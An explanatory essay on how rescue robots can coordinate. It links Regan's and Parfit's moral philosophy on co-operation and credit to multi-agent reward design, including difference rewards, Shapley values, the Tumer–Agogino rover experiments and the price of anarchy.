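Suppose robot 1 follows this procedure. If robot 2 is also willing and able to co-operate, the best plan is for both to lift, so robot 1 lifts. If robot 2 has a broken arm, the group consists of robot 1 alone, and its best plan is to keep still so that six people can get out. If robot 2 runs a crude program that lifts every beam it meets, robot 2 isn't a co-operator, but robot 1 should still lift, because that is the best response to robot 2 lifting.

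If two working robots both keep still, neither has acted wrongly under act utilitarianism. But at least one of them hasn't followed the procedure, because it failed either to recognise its partner as a co-operator or to do its part in the plan.

The first step is much harder than it sounds. For Regan, co-operators must share an aim, understand the situation, and know that the others do too. Suppose Poof pushes only because he mistakenly thinks it serves his own interests, and Whiff realises this and pushes too. They get the full 10 units, but Regan doesn't count this as co-operation. In principle, the beliefs he requires go on forever, since Whiff may need to know that Poof knows that Whiff understands, and so on. He settles for correct beliefs at the first few levels and no false ones higher up. His account also risks being circular, because whether robot 2 is a co-operator can depend on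 whether it has recognised robot 1 as one. Regan spends a chapter and an appendix on this problem, and admits that his theory still has a defect.

Following a required decision procedure can itself do harm. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* judges theories by the consequences of the acts they select and leaves out the side effects of deciding. *The Limits of Moral Theory* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, gives two kinds of case in which those side effects matter: the procedure may take too long, or a demon may threaten to torture someone if an agent uses it. The post concludes that no theory can guarantee the best result to those who satisfy it. Rescue robots do face the first problem. If the gap under the beam will close in two seconds and the robots need three to identify each other as co-operators, they would do better to skip that step.

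### Could the robots simply talk?

In the comments on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), an earlier post on the same blog, a reader objects that if Whiff and Poof can communicate, each does best by suggesting that they both push and then pushing. The reply is that they might agree to push and then both fail to do so. Each would still have done the best act available, given what the other did.

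Regan makes the same point at greater length. An agreement doesn't change the payoffs, so each agent should keep it if the other will and break it if the other won't. An agreement helps only if it changes what the agents expect of each other, and a shared goal doesn't ensure that it will. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had argued that two people about to collide on a pavement could avoid each other if one called out "Go to your left!" Regan agrees that this would work between English speakers, but only because they already have a practice of using words to inform each other. Without it, the call would be just a noise.

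The objection therefore fails against Regan's theoretical claim, but it is a strong objection in practice. Engineers can give robots a shared language and program them to act on it. When robot 2 receives the message "lift", it can rely on robot 1 to lift, so the difficulty largely disappears as long as the message arrives.

Suppose one message in ten gets lost. Both robots keep still by default. Robot 1 always lifts after sending "lift", but robot 2 lifts only if it receives the message. On average this saves 0.9 × 10 = 9 people, which is better than the six who get out if both robots keep still. But one time in ten, robot 1 lifts alone and nobody gets out.

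The average falls if robot 2 confirms that it has received the message and robot 1 lifts only when the confirmation arrives. Because the confirmation can get lost too, both robots lift 81% of the time, robot 2 lifts alone 9% of the time, and neither lifts 10% of the time. The average is then 0.81 × 10 + 0.10 × 6 = 8.7. Robot 1 would do better to lift even when no confirmation arrives, because the chance that robot 2 received the message and is lifting is then 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, which is above the threshold of 37.5%.

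Sending more confirmations can't make the robots certain to act alike, a difficulty that computer scientists call the two generals problem. Suppose a fixed exchange of messages guaranteed that the robots always made the same choice. The robot that sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it acts the same way in either case. The receiver must therefore also act the same way in either case, so the robots could do without the last message. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on back to the first, so robots that must always make the same choice can't let that choice depend on unreliable messages.

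Lost messages do little harm in the simplest version of the beam problem. Both robots know the payoffs in advance, so their designers could program them to always lift. Lost messages matter more when only one robot knows which action is right, for example when only that robot can see that the beam has cracked.

### "What should we do?"

Regan's beam-like case is what game theorists call a Hi-Lo game. The players do well only if their choices match, and one way of matching is better for everyone than the other. In *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Robert Sugden credits the philosopher David Hodgson with first noticing, in 1967, how puzzling these games are.

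Sugden gives an example from football. Player A is about to pass to player B, and they have no time to communicate. If both choose left, they have a 10% chance of scoring. If both choose right, the chance is 11%. Otherwise it is zero. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to choose right because that gives them the best chance. A objects that right is good for him only if B also chooses it, and that the coach hasn't given B a reason to choose it either.

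The numbers would be the same whether the players wanted a bonus for winning or cared only about the team, so selfishness isn't the problem. In Sugden's view, A and the coach are answering different questions. A asks, "What should I do, given what I expect B to do?", while the coach tells the players what they should do together. Players who ask "What should we do?" use what Sugden and Michael Bacharach call team reasoning. They look for the combination of choices that best serves the team's objective, and each does their part.

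The difference is easy to see in a robot's program. Let U(a, b) be the team payoff when robot 1 takes action a and robot 2 takes action b. An individual reasoner estimates the probability p(b) of each action its partner could take and chooses the a that maximises

Σ p(b) U(a, b), summed over the partner's possible actions b.

A team reasoner finds the pair of actions (a\*, b\*) with the highest team payoff U and does its own part, a\*. It doesn't need a forecast of the other robot's action, while the first program does, even though both use the same payoff. Giving a robot the team's goal therefore doesn't determine which kind of reasoner it is.

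The philosopher David Gauthier tried to solve Hi-Lo games without team reasoning. He added to ordinary individual rationality the principle that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, each player should do its part in that one. Sugden replies that this is already a principle about what the players should do as a group. A player who accepts only individual reasons would need grounds to expect the others to follow it, and Gauthier doesn't supply any.

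The simple version of team reasoning has the opposite weakness. A robot that always does its part in the best plan will lift the beam even if its partner is an individual reasoner that expects it to keep still, and nobody is rescued. Regan's first step, identifying the co-operators, guards against this mistake.

### The altruist's dilemma

The philosopher Max Khan Hayward describes the same difficulty among people who want to do as much good as possible in *Doing Our “Best”?*. Henry, a recent graduate considering working for political reform, asks an organisation in the effective altruism movement for advice. The movement tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of helping others. The advisers agree reform would do a great deal of good, but say it needs many supporters and is unlikely to get them. They tell Henry to find a well-paid job and give money to charity. Henry then realises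 that many equally committed graduates have received the same advice. If they had all chosen politics, the reform would probably have succeeded.

Assuming that the others choose at random makes matters worse. Suppose the reform needs all ten graduates and would do 100 units of good, while each graduate could do 5 units by giving to charity instead. If Henry thinks each of the other nine has an even chance of joining, the chance that they all will is 1 in 512, so his joining adds about 0.2 units on average, compared with 5 from charity. If all ten reason this way, they produce 50 units instead of 100. Joining is worthwhile only if Henry puts each person's chance of joining above about 72% (because 0.72 to the ninth power is about 0.05).

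Hayward's first remedy is that each graduate has a team reason to do their part in the best plan for the group. But if too few of the others accept or act on team reasons, Henry will waste his career on a failed campaign. And if each graduate waits to see whether the others will follow team reasons, they still face the original coordination problem.

Hayward concludes that individual reasons and team reasons are both basic. Individual reasons are reasons for each person to take the best option given what others will probably do, and team reasons are reasons for a group to pursue the best result it can reach together. He thinks neither can replace the other, because moral reasoning guides everyone at once. Henry has to respond to his peers' choices, but they are working through the same reasons, so he can't settle what he ought to do just by predicting their choices first.

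This is a convincing diagnosis, but it leaves Henry without an answer when the two kinds of reason conflict. Hayward considers abandoning the idea of a best action and judging only whether social norms are useful, but he prefers to change the situation so that the conflict doesn't arise. If people belong to organisations whose members co-operate by default, each can predict that the others will join in, and joining in is then also the best individual choice. He says such groups also need a sense of solidarity, and sanctions against members who act on their own.

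The designers of a rescue team can make the prediction true by programming both robots, whereas the advisers in Hayward's story can only offer reasons, which each graduate is free to reject.

### The act-utilitarian replies

In *What We Together Do*, a draft he describes as very rough, Derek Parfit (1988) argues that Regan's problem doesn't require a new theory. He distinguishes what would be right if an agent knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what it has reason to believe. Regan's argument concerns the first, but an agent deciding what to do can only aim at the second. In the beam case, the agent must therefore estimate how likely its partner is to lift. Parfit thinks this is easy because one outcome is uniquely best, both agents can see that it is, and each should expect the other to aim for it. He adds that even an agent who thought its partner equally likely to lift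 or not should aim for that outcome.

If a theory must also find fault with two agents who both keep still, Parfit would add to act utilitarianism the claim that each acted rightly but together they acted wrongly. He compares this to a group whose members are each weak but strong together. In the comments on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar proposal. The reply there is that only individuals make decisions, so it is unclear how anyone should act on the extra claim. Parfit accepts that only individuals decide, but says his claim states an ideal and isn't meant to guide action.

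Almeida (1994), in *Collective Rationality and Simple Utilitarian Theories*, defends act utilitarianism differently, arguing that a group never does better when its members fail to meet their actual obligations. If neither robot lifts, each is obliged to keep still, but if both had lifted, each would have been obliged to lift, so they meet their obligations in either case. This argument is correct, and it answers the objection that act utilitarianism requires agents to do harm. But it gives the robots no reason to reach the equilibrium that saves ten people instead of the one that saves six.

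Parfit's reply is the more useful one for robots, because it shows that besides a shared goal, each agent needs to be able to predict what the other will do. He explains how they can do this using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a choice that stands out to both. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most will say "heads". Parfit also imagines a rescue in which two agents who can't communicate each choose A, B or C. They save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B or both choose C, and nobody if their choices differ. He argues that they should choose A, because it is the only one that stands out. If each picked B or C at random, they would match half the time and save five people on average.

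Salience isn't always available, and Parfit admits that an agent can have good but misleading evidence. If a credible joker tells each agent that the other will choose the worse option, then under act utilitarianism both should choose it. Parfit blames the joker and argues that a policy of ignoring such evidence would do more harm than good overall, which is plausible when partners really do break down.

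Regan and Parfit disagree less about practice than about what a moral theory is for. Regan claims that a shared goal doesn't by itself guarantee the best result, while Parfit relies on the further fact that both agents find the same outcome obvious. This is often a safe assumption about people, but two robots from different manufacturers may not select the same outcome unless someone has made sure that they do.

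### What designers can settle in advance

The most direct solution is a shared plan. The designers work out the best combination of actions for each situation they expect and load the plan into every robot. For the beam, the plan would be "both lift". Each robot then has good reason to expect its partner to lift, so its own best choice is to lift too.

For situations they can't list, designers can set a convention, a regular way of acting that each robot has reason to follow because the others do. "Pass on the right in corridors" works as well as "pass on the left", as long as every robot uses the same one. Human conventions can grow out of details that have nothing to do with the payoffs. Sugden discusses an example set in 1910, in which a woman is taking the train to London and a friend has agreed to meet her at the station. They realise too late that two trains arrive at the same time,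 at different stations. She has to decide which train to take, and her friend which one to meet. They like the stations equally, but one railway line carries more passengers, so both choose that line. Two programs that used only payoffs would have to treat the stations alike, and if each picked one at random, they would meet only half the time.

A robot also needs a description of the situation in which something stands out. In one of Bacharach's games, as Sugden describes it, two players see the same ten shapes, nine triangles and one circle, and win if they mark the same one. They have a one-in-ten chance of matching if they mark shapes at random, but they always match if both notice the circle and mark it. If one robot's software has no category for circles, the two robots can't use the circle as a focal point.

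Sometimes identical robots need to act differently. In the two-site example, where A had six people and B had two, the best plan was to send one robot to each site. Two robots running the same program with the same information will go to the same site unless they choose at random. Regan discusses the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that agents in such cases should all use whichever random rule would be best if everyone used it. Here that rule is to go to A with probability 0.75, which saves 6.5 people on average. A tie-breaking rule such as "the robot with the lower serial number goes to A" saves all eight.

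A tie-breaking rule should depend on something the robots can't disagree about, such as their serial numbers. A rule that sends the nearer robot to A can fail when the robots are almost equally far from A, because small measurement errors can lead each to conclude that the other is nearer. Both then go to B and save two people.

Plans also need to cover a partner's failure. A reader's comment on *The Limits of Moral Theory* proposes that everyone should do their part in a plan chosen beforehand, and the reply is that this makes things worse if the other agent doesn't follow the plan. Designers could add the instruction "keep still if your partner has failed", which gives the robot something like Regan's first step. But both robots have to agree on who has failed. If robot 1's faulty sensor wrongly shows that robot 2 is broken, robot 1 keeps still, robot 2 lifts alone and the gap closes. A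 warning light on robot 2 that both robots can check is a safer trigger than robot 1's own assessment.

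## How much of a rescue to credit to each robot

A shared plan covers only the situations its designers foresaw. In any other situation, a robot has to work out for itself where it will do the most good, and the answer depends on how much of a joint rescue it credits to itself. Philosophers have debated how to divide such credit among people, often using two rescue missions from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

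### Parfit's two rescue missions

In the first mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Three people are already going to the platform. A fourth, Ann, can join them, or she can go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place on the platform.

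One way to count Ann's achievement is by equal share, as in the two-site example. She would get 100/4 = 25 for joining and 10 for going elsewhere, so she would join. The miners would live and the ten others would die. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, puts her share at 20 because he also counts the fifth person on the platform, but she would still join.

The alternative is to credit Ann with her marginal contribution, which is the number of people saved with her action minus the number saved without it. If Ann stayed at home, the fifth person would step in and the miners would survive. Joining therefore contributes 100 − 100 = 0, and going elsewhere contributes 110 − 100 = 10.

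The second mission has no fifth person, so all 100 miners die if Ann doesn't join, but she could save fifty people elsewhere. If she is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, she gets 25 for joining and 50 for going elsewhere, so she goes elsewhere. If she is credited with her marginal contribution instead, she gets 100 for joining and still 50 for going elsewhere, so she joins.

| | First mission: join | First mission: go elsewhere | Second mission: join | Second mission: go elsewhere |
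|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal share** | 25 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| **Marginal contribution** | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| **People saved in total** | 100 | 110 | 100 | 50 |

Equal share gives the wrong advice in both missions. In the first, it gives Ann too much credit by counting miners who would have lived anyway. In the second, it gives her too little by crediting her with only a quarter of the miners, although all hundred depend on her. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) concludes that only the totals in the bottom row matter, and that dividing them by the size of the group adds no moral insight.

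Equal share also depends on who counts as a member of the group. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post that defends Parfit's view, compares paying $100 to a person who delivers life-saving medicine with paying $100 to a robot that delivers it. If people share credit only with other people, the second payment counts for twice as much, although each saves one life. The designers of a rescue team would similarly have to decide whether a drone that only relays radio messages counts as one of the robots at a site, and their decision would change where the other robots go.

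### When the credits don't add up

In the second mission, each of the four rescuers has a marginal contribution of 100, so their contributions add up to 400, although they save only 100 people. According to the blog post, this is not double counting, because the contributions need not add up to the total. Each one measures how many more people would have died if that rescuer had stayed away. Similarly, if a panel of three judges splits two to one, each of the two majority votes decides the result.

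A harder case gives all four rescuers the chance to save fifty people elsewhere. They would save 200 people separately and only 100 together. If each thinks "I get 100 for joining and 50 for leaving", all four join. According to *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, this reasoning is careless about what the others would do. If the others would also leave when one person leaves, then leaving saves 200 people instead of 100. If they would leave in any case, joining saves nobody. Joining is best only if the other three will be on the platform whatever happens, and then it is the right choice, because it saves 100 people instead of 50. (The post gives these last two figures as 200 and 100, which seems to be a slip.)

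This is a good defence of the advice to each person, but it doesn't help four people who choose at the same time. Whether all four join or all four go elsewhere, none of them can do better by being the only one to switch. So even with credit for marginal contribution, the group can get stuck at the worse of these two equilibria, as the two robots with the beam could.

Marginal contributions can also add up to less than the number of people rescued. In the two-site example, where site A has six people and site B has two, suppose both robots go to A. Each robot's marginal contribution is 6 − 6 = 0, because the other could have rescued all six people alone. An operator who scrapped every robot with a contribution of zero would scrap both and leave all six people without a rescuer.

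Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, separates marginal contribution from causal responsibility. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, both are causally responsible for his death, though neither made a difference to whether he died. Parfit handles such cases by looking for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that this is inconsistent with Parfit's rejection of equal share, because it makes taking part in a harmful group matter, while the rejection implies that taking part doesn't matter. Petersson replies that such an act can be wrong because of its own causal role in the harm, so Parfit's examples don't show that mere participation matters.

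The dispute makes little difference to a robot's choice of its next action, but it matters to an operator who wants to know which robots did the work. A reader's comment under the blog post makes a similar distinction. The post criticises the philosopher Leif Wenar, who asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria when the developers of bed nets and the boy's mother also played a part. The reader suggests that Wenar was dividing credit fairly after the event, which is a different task from deciding what to do.

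### Four payoffs for a robot

A designer can use either kind of credit as a robot's payoff, along with two others. Let U be the team payoff under the current plan, and let U₋ᵢ be the team payoff if robot i did nothing while the other robots acted as before. Robot i's payoff could be:

- the team total, U;
- an equal share, V/k, where V is the number of people rescued at its site and k is the number of robots there;
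- its marginal contribution, U − U₋ᵢ;
- its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the robots could have joined the team.

Engineers often call the marginal contribution the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. When they use it to train a robot, they also call it a "difference reward".

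The Shapley value comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley. For n robots, the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [U(Pᵢ and i) − U(Pᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and Pᵢ is the set of robots that come before robot i in each order.

Suppose a digging robot can rescue eight people from a collapsed cellar on its own. A second robot, which uses a microphone to locate people under rubble, can't rescue anyone on its own, but with its help the digger can rescue twelve. The listening robot's marginal contribution is 12 − 8 = 4, and the digger's is 12 − 0 = 12. A robot's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over the two orders in which the robots could join the team. The listening robot adds 0 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its value is 2. The digger adds 8 if it joins first and 12 if it joins second, so its value is 10. Shapley values always add up to the total, which here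 is 12.

Now suppose the listening robot could instead go to another building and rescue three people there by itself, while the digger stays at the cellar. In a second version, it could rescue five.

| Listening robot's payoff | Help at the cellar | Rescue three elsewhere | Rescue five elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team total** | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| **Equal share** | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| **Marginal contribution** | 4 | 3 | 5 |
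| **Shapley value** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The team saves the most people if the robot helps at the cellar when the other building holds three people and leaves when that building holds five. Crediting the robot with the team total or with its marginal contribution leads to the right choice in both cases. Under equal share, the robot stays at the cellar even when it could save five people elsewhere. Under the Shapley value, it leaves even when it could save only three, because the digger gets half the credit for the four people whom only the pair could reach.

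If the robots at a site are interchangeable, the Shapley value gives each an equal share. At site A, the first robot to arrive adds six rescues and the second adds none, so each has a Shapley value of 3, and self-interested robots still crowd into A. The value also takes a lot of computation. Ten robots can join a team in 3,628,800 different orders, and even a method that groups similar orders needs the payoff for 1,024 possible teams.

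Designers still have reasons to use it. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, call it a promising choice because it often produces games whose equilibria are nearly as good as the best plan. The team in the cellar example loses one rescue in twelve by using it, and in some problems a designer can prove a limit on such losses in advance.

### Why marginal contribution rises with the total

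The agreement between the top and third rows of the table is no accident. Suppose robot i switches from action a to action b while the others keep to their own actions. Then U₋ᵢ, the team payoff without robot i, is the same before and after the switch, and robot i's payoff changes by

[U(b) − U₋ᵢ] − [U(a) − U₋ᵢ]
= U(b) − U(a).

The robot's payoff therefore rises exactly when the team total rises, and by the same amount. *Decentralized Game-Theoretic Control for Dynamic Task Allocation Problems for Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakolas and Lee, 2020) gives essentially this proof for agents that choose among tasks at different places. Game theorists call a game with this property an exact potential game. This one is the unweighted form of the game that Butler and colleagues' exploring robots play, and in both games the robots can get stuck at a poor equilibrium.

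The proof works for any subtracted term that robot i's own action doesn't affect. A designer can therefore subtract something else, such as what the team would achieve if robot i took a standard or average action, and the robot will still rank its actions correctly.

### Assigning vehicles to targets

A robot also needs less information to calculate its marginal contribution than to calculate the team total, which requires reports from every site. Rescues at other sites appear in both U and U₋ᵢ and cancel out, so the robot needs information only about the robots at its own site.

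Arslan, Marden and Shamma (2007), whose work was the main inspiration for Bakolas and Lee, compared payoffs for a group of vehicles dividing a set of targets among themselves. They wanted a payoff that was aligned with the team's objective, so that a vehicle couldn't gain by making the total worse, and localised, so that a vehicle could calculate it from nearby information. The full team total is aligned but not localised. Counting only the targets within a vehicle's range keeps the payoff aligned, because the vehicle can't affect any others, but the vehicle must then know what every vehicle is doing about each of those targets. An equal share of the chosen target's value is localised but may not be aligned, while marginal contribution is both.

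In problems of this kind, a vehicle may fail. Suppose target j has a value of Vⱼ and vehicle i succeeds there with probability pᵢⱼ. If the vehicles succeed or fail independently, the expected value at the target is

Vⱼ × [1 − Π(1 − pᵢⱼ)],

where the product Π runs over the vehicles that chose it. Take two targets worth 10 and 6, and two vehicles that each succeed half the time. If both choose the first target, the expected value is 10 × (1 − 0.25) = 7.5. If they split up, it is 5 + 3 = 8. Under equal shares, each vehicle gets 3.75 at the first target and would get only 3 by moving to the second, so neither moves. A vehicle paid its marginal contribution compares 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 with 3, and it moves.

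Each vehicle can use its payoff to compare plans, but the vehicles still need a way to reach a good one. Arslan, Marden and Shamma had them negotiate by repeatedly proposing targets. In one procedure, each vehicle records how much better it would have done with each of the other targets, gives more weight to recent rounds, and sometimes repeats its last choice. In another, the vehicles revise their choices one at a time and usually pick the better option. An occasional worse choice can move the group out of a poor equilibrium. In simulations, the vehicles consistently reached assignments close to the best one when their payoffs were well designed.

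Bakolas and Lee point out that these procedures are certain to settle only if the payoffs stay the same during the negotiation. The payoffs change when vehicles are already moving, because a target gets easier to reach as a vehicle approaches it. In their version, the agents keep negotiating as they travel and recalculate how hard the targets are to reach each time they change tasks.

### Why a robot learns slowly from the team total

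Even if marginal contribution and the team total always rank a robot's actions the same way, the choice between them matters when robots have to learn by trial and error which actions are good.

Suppose a robot is comparing two search routes, one of which raises the team total by one rescue on average. The number of people each teammate rescues varies randomly from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2. The robot tries each route n times and compares the average team totals. With m teammates, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(8m/n). A common rule is to trust a difference if it is at least twice its standard error. For a difference of one rescue, the standard error must be 0.5 or less, so n must be at least 32m. The robot therefore has to try each route 96 times if it has three teammates and 1,248 times if it has 39.

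If a robot's payoff is its marginal contribution, and its teammates would rescue the same people without it, the teammates' results cancel out, so a few runs may be enough to judge what the robot has done. In practice, the teammates are also learning, which makes the team total an even less reliable guide to one robot's contribution.

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, call this property learnability. They define it as how strongly the payoff responds to the agent's own actions, divided by how strongly it responds to the other agents' actions. They compare the team total to stock options, which align employees' interests with the company's. Stock options usually work better in small companies, because employees of a large company can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

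### The simulated rovers

Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Agogino, at the University of Texas, tested these ideas on simulated rovers. The rovers moved around a grid collecting tokens worth between 0 and 1, which stood for rocks of scientific interest on Mars. A token counted only for the first rover to reach it, and all tokens returned at the end of each episode. One set-up had 40 rovers with 20 moves each on a 20 × 20 grid, and another had 100 rovers with 32 moves each on a 32 × 32 grid. The rovers had 1,000 episodes to learn to collect as much total value as possible.

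The researchers gave the rovers one of five payoffs. A selfish rover earned the value of the tokens it picked up, and another kind of rover earned the team total. The other three payoffs were difference rewards, which compared the team total with what it would have been if the rover had been absent or had taken some kind of average action.

In the first test, the most valuable tokens were in one corner. Selfish rovers crowded into it and did worse than rovers that moved at random. Rovers rewarded with the team total did slightly better than selfish ones but learned slowly. Rovers with any of the three difference rewards did very well, and one version that used an average action came close to the best possible result. When the researchers varied the team's size from 10 to 100 rovers, keeping the difficulty about the same, the team total worked reasonably well for small teams but much worse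 for large ones. Team size had little effect on rovers with difference rewards.

Selfish rovers did better when a ridge of moderately valuable tokens ran along one side of the map, because even a crowd of rovers collected plenty on the way. They did worse again when the valuable areas were scattered at random. The difference rewards worked well on all three maps.

A smaller example shows how the selfish rovers went wrong. Two rovers stand in a row of six squares, and each can move twice. Rover 1 can reach a token worth 10 in two moves. Rover 2 can reach the same token in one move, or go the other way and pick up a token worth 5. If rover 2 is selfish, it takes the 10 and leaves rover 1 with nothing, since switching would lower its own payoff. If its payoff is its marginal contribution, it gets 10 − 10 = 0 for that token, because rover 1 would have collected it, and 5 for the other. It therefore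 takes the smaller token, and the pair collects 15 instead of 10. Rover 2 is in the same position as Ann in Parfit's first mission.

These experiments are strong evidence that the team total is a poor training signal for dozens of simple learners working at once. They are weaker evidence about a rescue team of five or six robots, since the team total did much better in small teams. The simulator also tracked where every rover had been, so it could calculate exactly what the team would have collected without any one of them. One rover could collect a token alone, whereas a rescue may need several robots working together.

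Some versions of the payoff are hard to calculate, even in a simulator. In theory, the best baseline is the team's average result over everything the rover might have done. A rover with four possible moves and ten steps has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible routes. The average also depends on how likely the rover is to take each route, and those probabilities change as soon as it starts learning from the new payoff. Tumer and Agogino therefore treated every move as equally likely and looked only one step back. With these shortcuts, the theoretically best payoff did no better than one that compared the team's result with what it would have been without the rover.

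### Swarm robots that estimate their own effect

A real robot has no simulator to calculate what would have happened without it. In *Swarms Can be Rational*, Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka (2019) tried to let simple robots estimate this from their own measurements. Their robots share a workspace and often get in each other's way. Whenever a robot is about to collide with another, it chooses how to avoid the collision, such as by backing off for a shorter or longer time, and then works until the next one.

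Let A be the time a robot spends avoiding the collision and P the time it then works undisturbed. Douchan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the team payoff is highest when the robots lose the smallest share of their time to avoiding collisions. To find its marginal effect on that loss, a robot would need to know how much time it cost the others, which it can't measure. It therefore estimates its effect as

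(A + n × A₀) / (A + P),

where n is the number of robots it forced to take avoiding action and A₀ is a guess at the time each of them lost. One of their guesses for A₀ is the average time taken by the robot's own quickest method. Lower values are better.

For example, suppose a robot can back off for 2 seconds and then work for 18, or back off for 5 seconds and then work for 15. If it counts only its own time, its estimated loss is 2/20 = 0.1 with the short method and 5/20 = 0.25 with the long one, so it chooses the short one. But if the short method also forces two other robots out of the way for 2 seconds each, and the long one disturbs no other robot, the estimate for the short method rises to (2 + 2 × 2)/20 = 0.3, and the robot chooses the long one.

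Douchan and colleagues tested the method on Krembots, cylindrical robots 10.5 cm tall that can detect collisions but not their own location. Teams of four and eight searched at random for stations where they could pick up pucks and bring them home. Each run lasted an hour, and the researchers counted the pucks retrieved in the last 15 minutes. The robots chose between evading for half a second and for ten seconds. The new learning procedure outperformed an earlier one, whether the robots estimated the time others lost because of them or ignored it. These trials are therefore weak evidence that counting others' lost time helps.

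They also used a simulated warehouse, where robots carry letters to stations that assemble words. They compared four payoffs based on the number of letters delivered, with more than 100 runs each. An estimate of the robot's marginal contribution did better than the team total, the robot's own deliveries, or a comparison with its average action, which agrees with the rover experiments. But payoffs based on time lost to collisions did better still, even the kind that ignored the effect on other robots. So a payoff that a robot can measure well may be more useful than a rough estimate of a theoretically better one.

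Some of the gap in that last comparison may come from how often the robots chose at random to explore. The rate was 10% for robots with payoffs based on letters, but only 2% for those with payoffs based on lost time.

The theory also assumes that all robots collide at the same moment and that removing one robot doesn't change how long the others work between collisions. Douchan and colleagues acknowledge that real swarms have separate collisions in different places at once, and leave this for later work.

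### Estimating what would have happened

A robot that misjudges what its team would have done without it still ranks its actions correctly if the error is the same for every action. For example, if it believes its teammates would have rescued three people without it, and the true number is five, all its payoffs are too high by two. The ranking can go wrong when the error differs between actions. In the two-site example, suppose both robots are at site A and robot 1 can't see robot 2 behind the rubble. Robot 1 credits itself with six rescues there, although its true contribution is zero, so it never goes to help the two people at B.

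The standard formula also assumes that the other robots would have acted the same way without robot i, and this assumption fails in Parfit's first mission. If Ann joins the others on the platform, the fifth person stays at home. If Ann is removed and everyone else's actions stay the same, only three people are on the platform and the miners die. Her contribution then seems to be 100 rather than 0, and she makes the wrong choice. To choose correctly, she has to predict that the fifth person would have taken her place. A robot team with reserves needs the same kind of prediction. Designers can calculate it from the rules that the reserve robots follow, or train a model to predict the outcome, as some methods for training neural networks do.

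Difference rewards also give a robot no guidance when a partner it needs isn't there. In Parfit's second mission, a rescuer who reaches the platform alone contributes nothing, the same as one who stays at home. Suppose four robots must learn to meet at the mine, and each starts by picking one of ten sites at random. When one goes to the mine, the other three will all be there only once in 1,000 tries on average. The rest of the time, its reward is zero and it learns nothing about how valuable the mine could be. Rewarding it with the team total doesn't help, because that doesn't change either.

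A designer could credit a robot with what the group would have achieved if the missing partners had been present. The first robot to reach the mine would get 100 points and learn to go back, which makes it more likely that the others will meet it there. But its reward would no longer track the number of people the team actually rescues. A robot credited with 100 imaginary rescues at the mine would stay there alone even if it could save 50 real people elsewhere. Designers should therefore use imaginary partners only early in training and count only real rescues after that.

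## How far a stable plan can fall below the best plan

Robots that share a payoff can still get stuck in a poor plan when improving it requires two of them to change their actions at once. The number of lives lost as a result depends on the disaster and on how the robots are rewarded.

### A drone, a crawler and three sites

Suppose site A holds five trapped people, site B four and site C one. A drone can reach A or B, and a crawler can reach A or C. As in the two-site example, one robot can rescue everyone at a site, so a second adds nothing. The table shows the total number of people the team rescues, which is also each robot's reward.

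| | Crawler goes to A | Crawler goes to C |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone goes to A** | 5 | 6 |
| **Drone goes to B** | 9 | 5 |

The best plan sends the drone to B and the crawler to A, and saves nine people. Suppose instead that the drone has settled on A and the crawler on C, which saves six. If the drone moves to B, the team rescues four people there instead of five at A, and the total falls to five. If the crawler moves to A, it adds nothing and abandons the person at C, so the total also falls to five. Neither robot can improve the total by moving alone, so both stay, and three more people die than under the best plan. As in Regan's case of Whiff and Poof, both would have to change to do better.

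Now suppose each robot earns an equal share of the rescues at its site. The table gives the drone's payoff, then the crawler's.

| | Crawler goes to A | Crawler goes to C |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone goes to A** | 2.5, 2.5 (5 saved) | 5, 1 (6 saved) |
| **Drone goes to B** | 4, 5 (9 saved) | 4, 1 (5 saved) |

With the drone at A and the crawler at C, the crawler earns 1 and would earn 2.5 at A, so it moves. The drone's payoff at A then drops from 5 to 2.5, and it leaves for B, where it earns 4. With the drone at B and the crawler at A, neither robot can gain by moving. If the drone starts at B and the crawler at C, the crawler moves to A to raise its payoff from 1 to 5. The best plan is therefore the only equilibrium.

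The crawler's move to A briefly lowers the number of people saved from six to five, so a team-minded crawler does not make it. The move helps only because it pushes the drone towards B. In the two-site example, the same attraction to an occupied site drew both robots to A and left two people behind, so neither payoff is better in every disaster.

### The price of anarchy

Game theorists measure this kind of loss with the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. For rescues, it is the number of people saved in the worst equilibrium divided by the number saved under the best plan. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. (Some papers divide the other way.)

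| | Team total | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-site example** | 8/8 = 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| **Three-site example** | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 9/9 = 1 |

The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the best plan. Under a common payoff it is always 1, because the best plan is an equilibrium. Let a\* be a plan with the highest team payoff U. If any one robot changes its action while the others keep theirs, the result is another possible plan, so its U can't be higher than that of a\*. Each robot's payoff is U, so the robot that changed gains nothing, and a\* is therefore an equilibrium.

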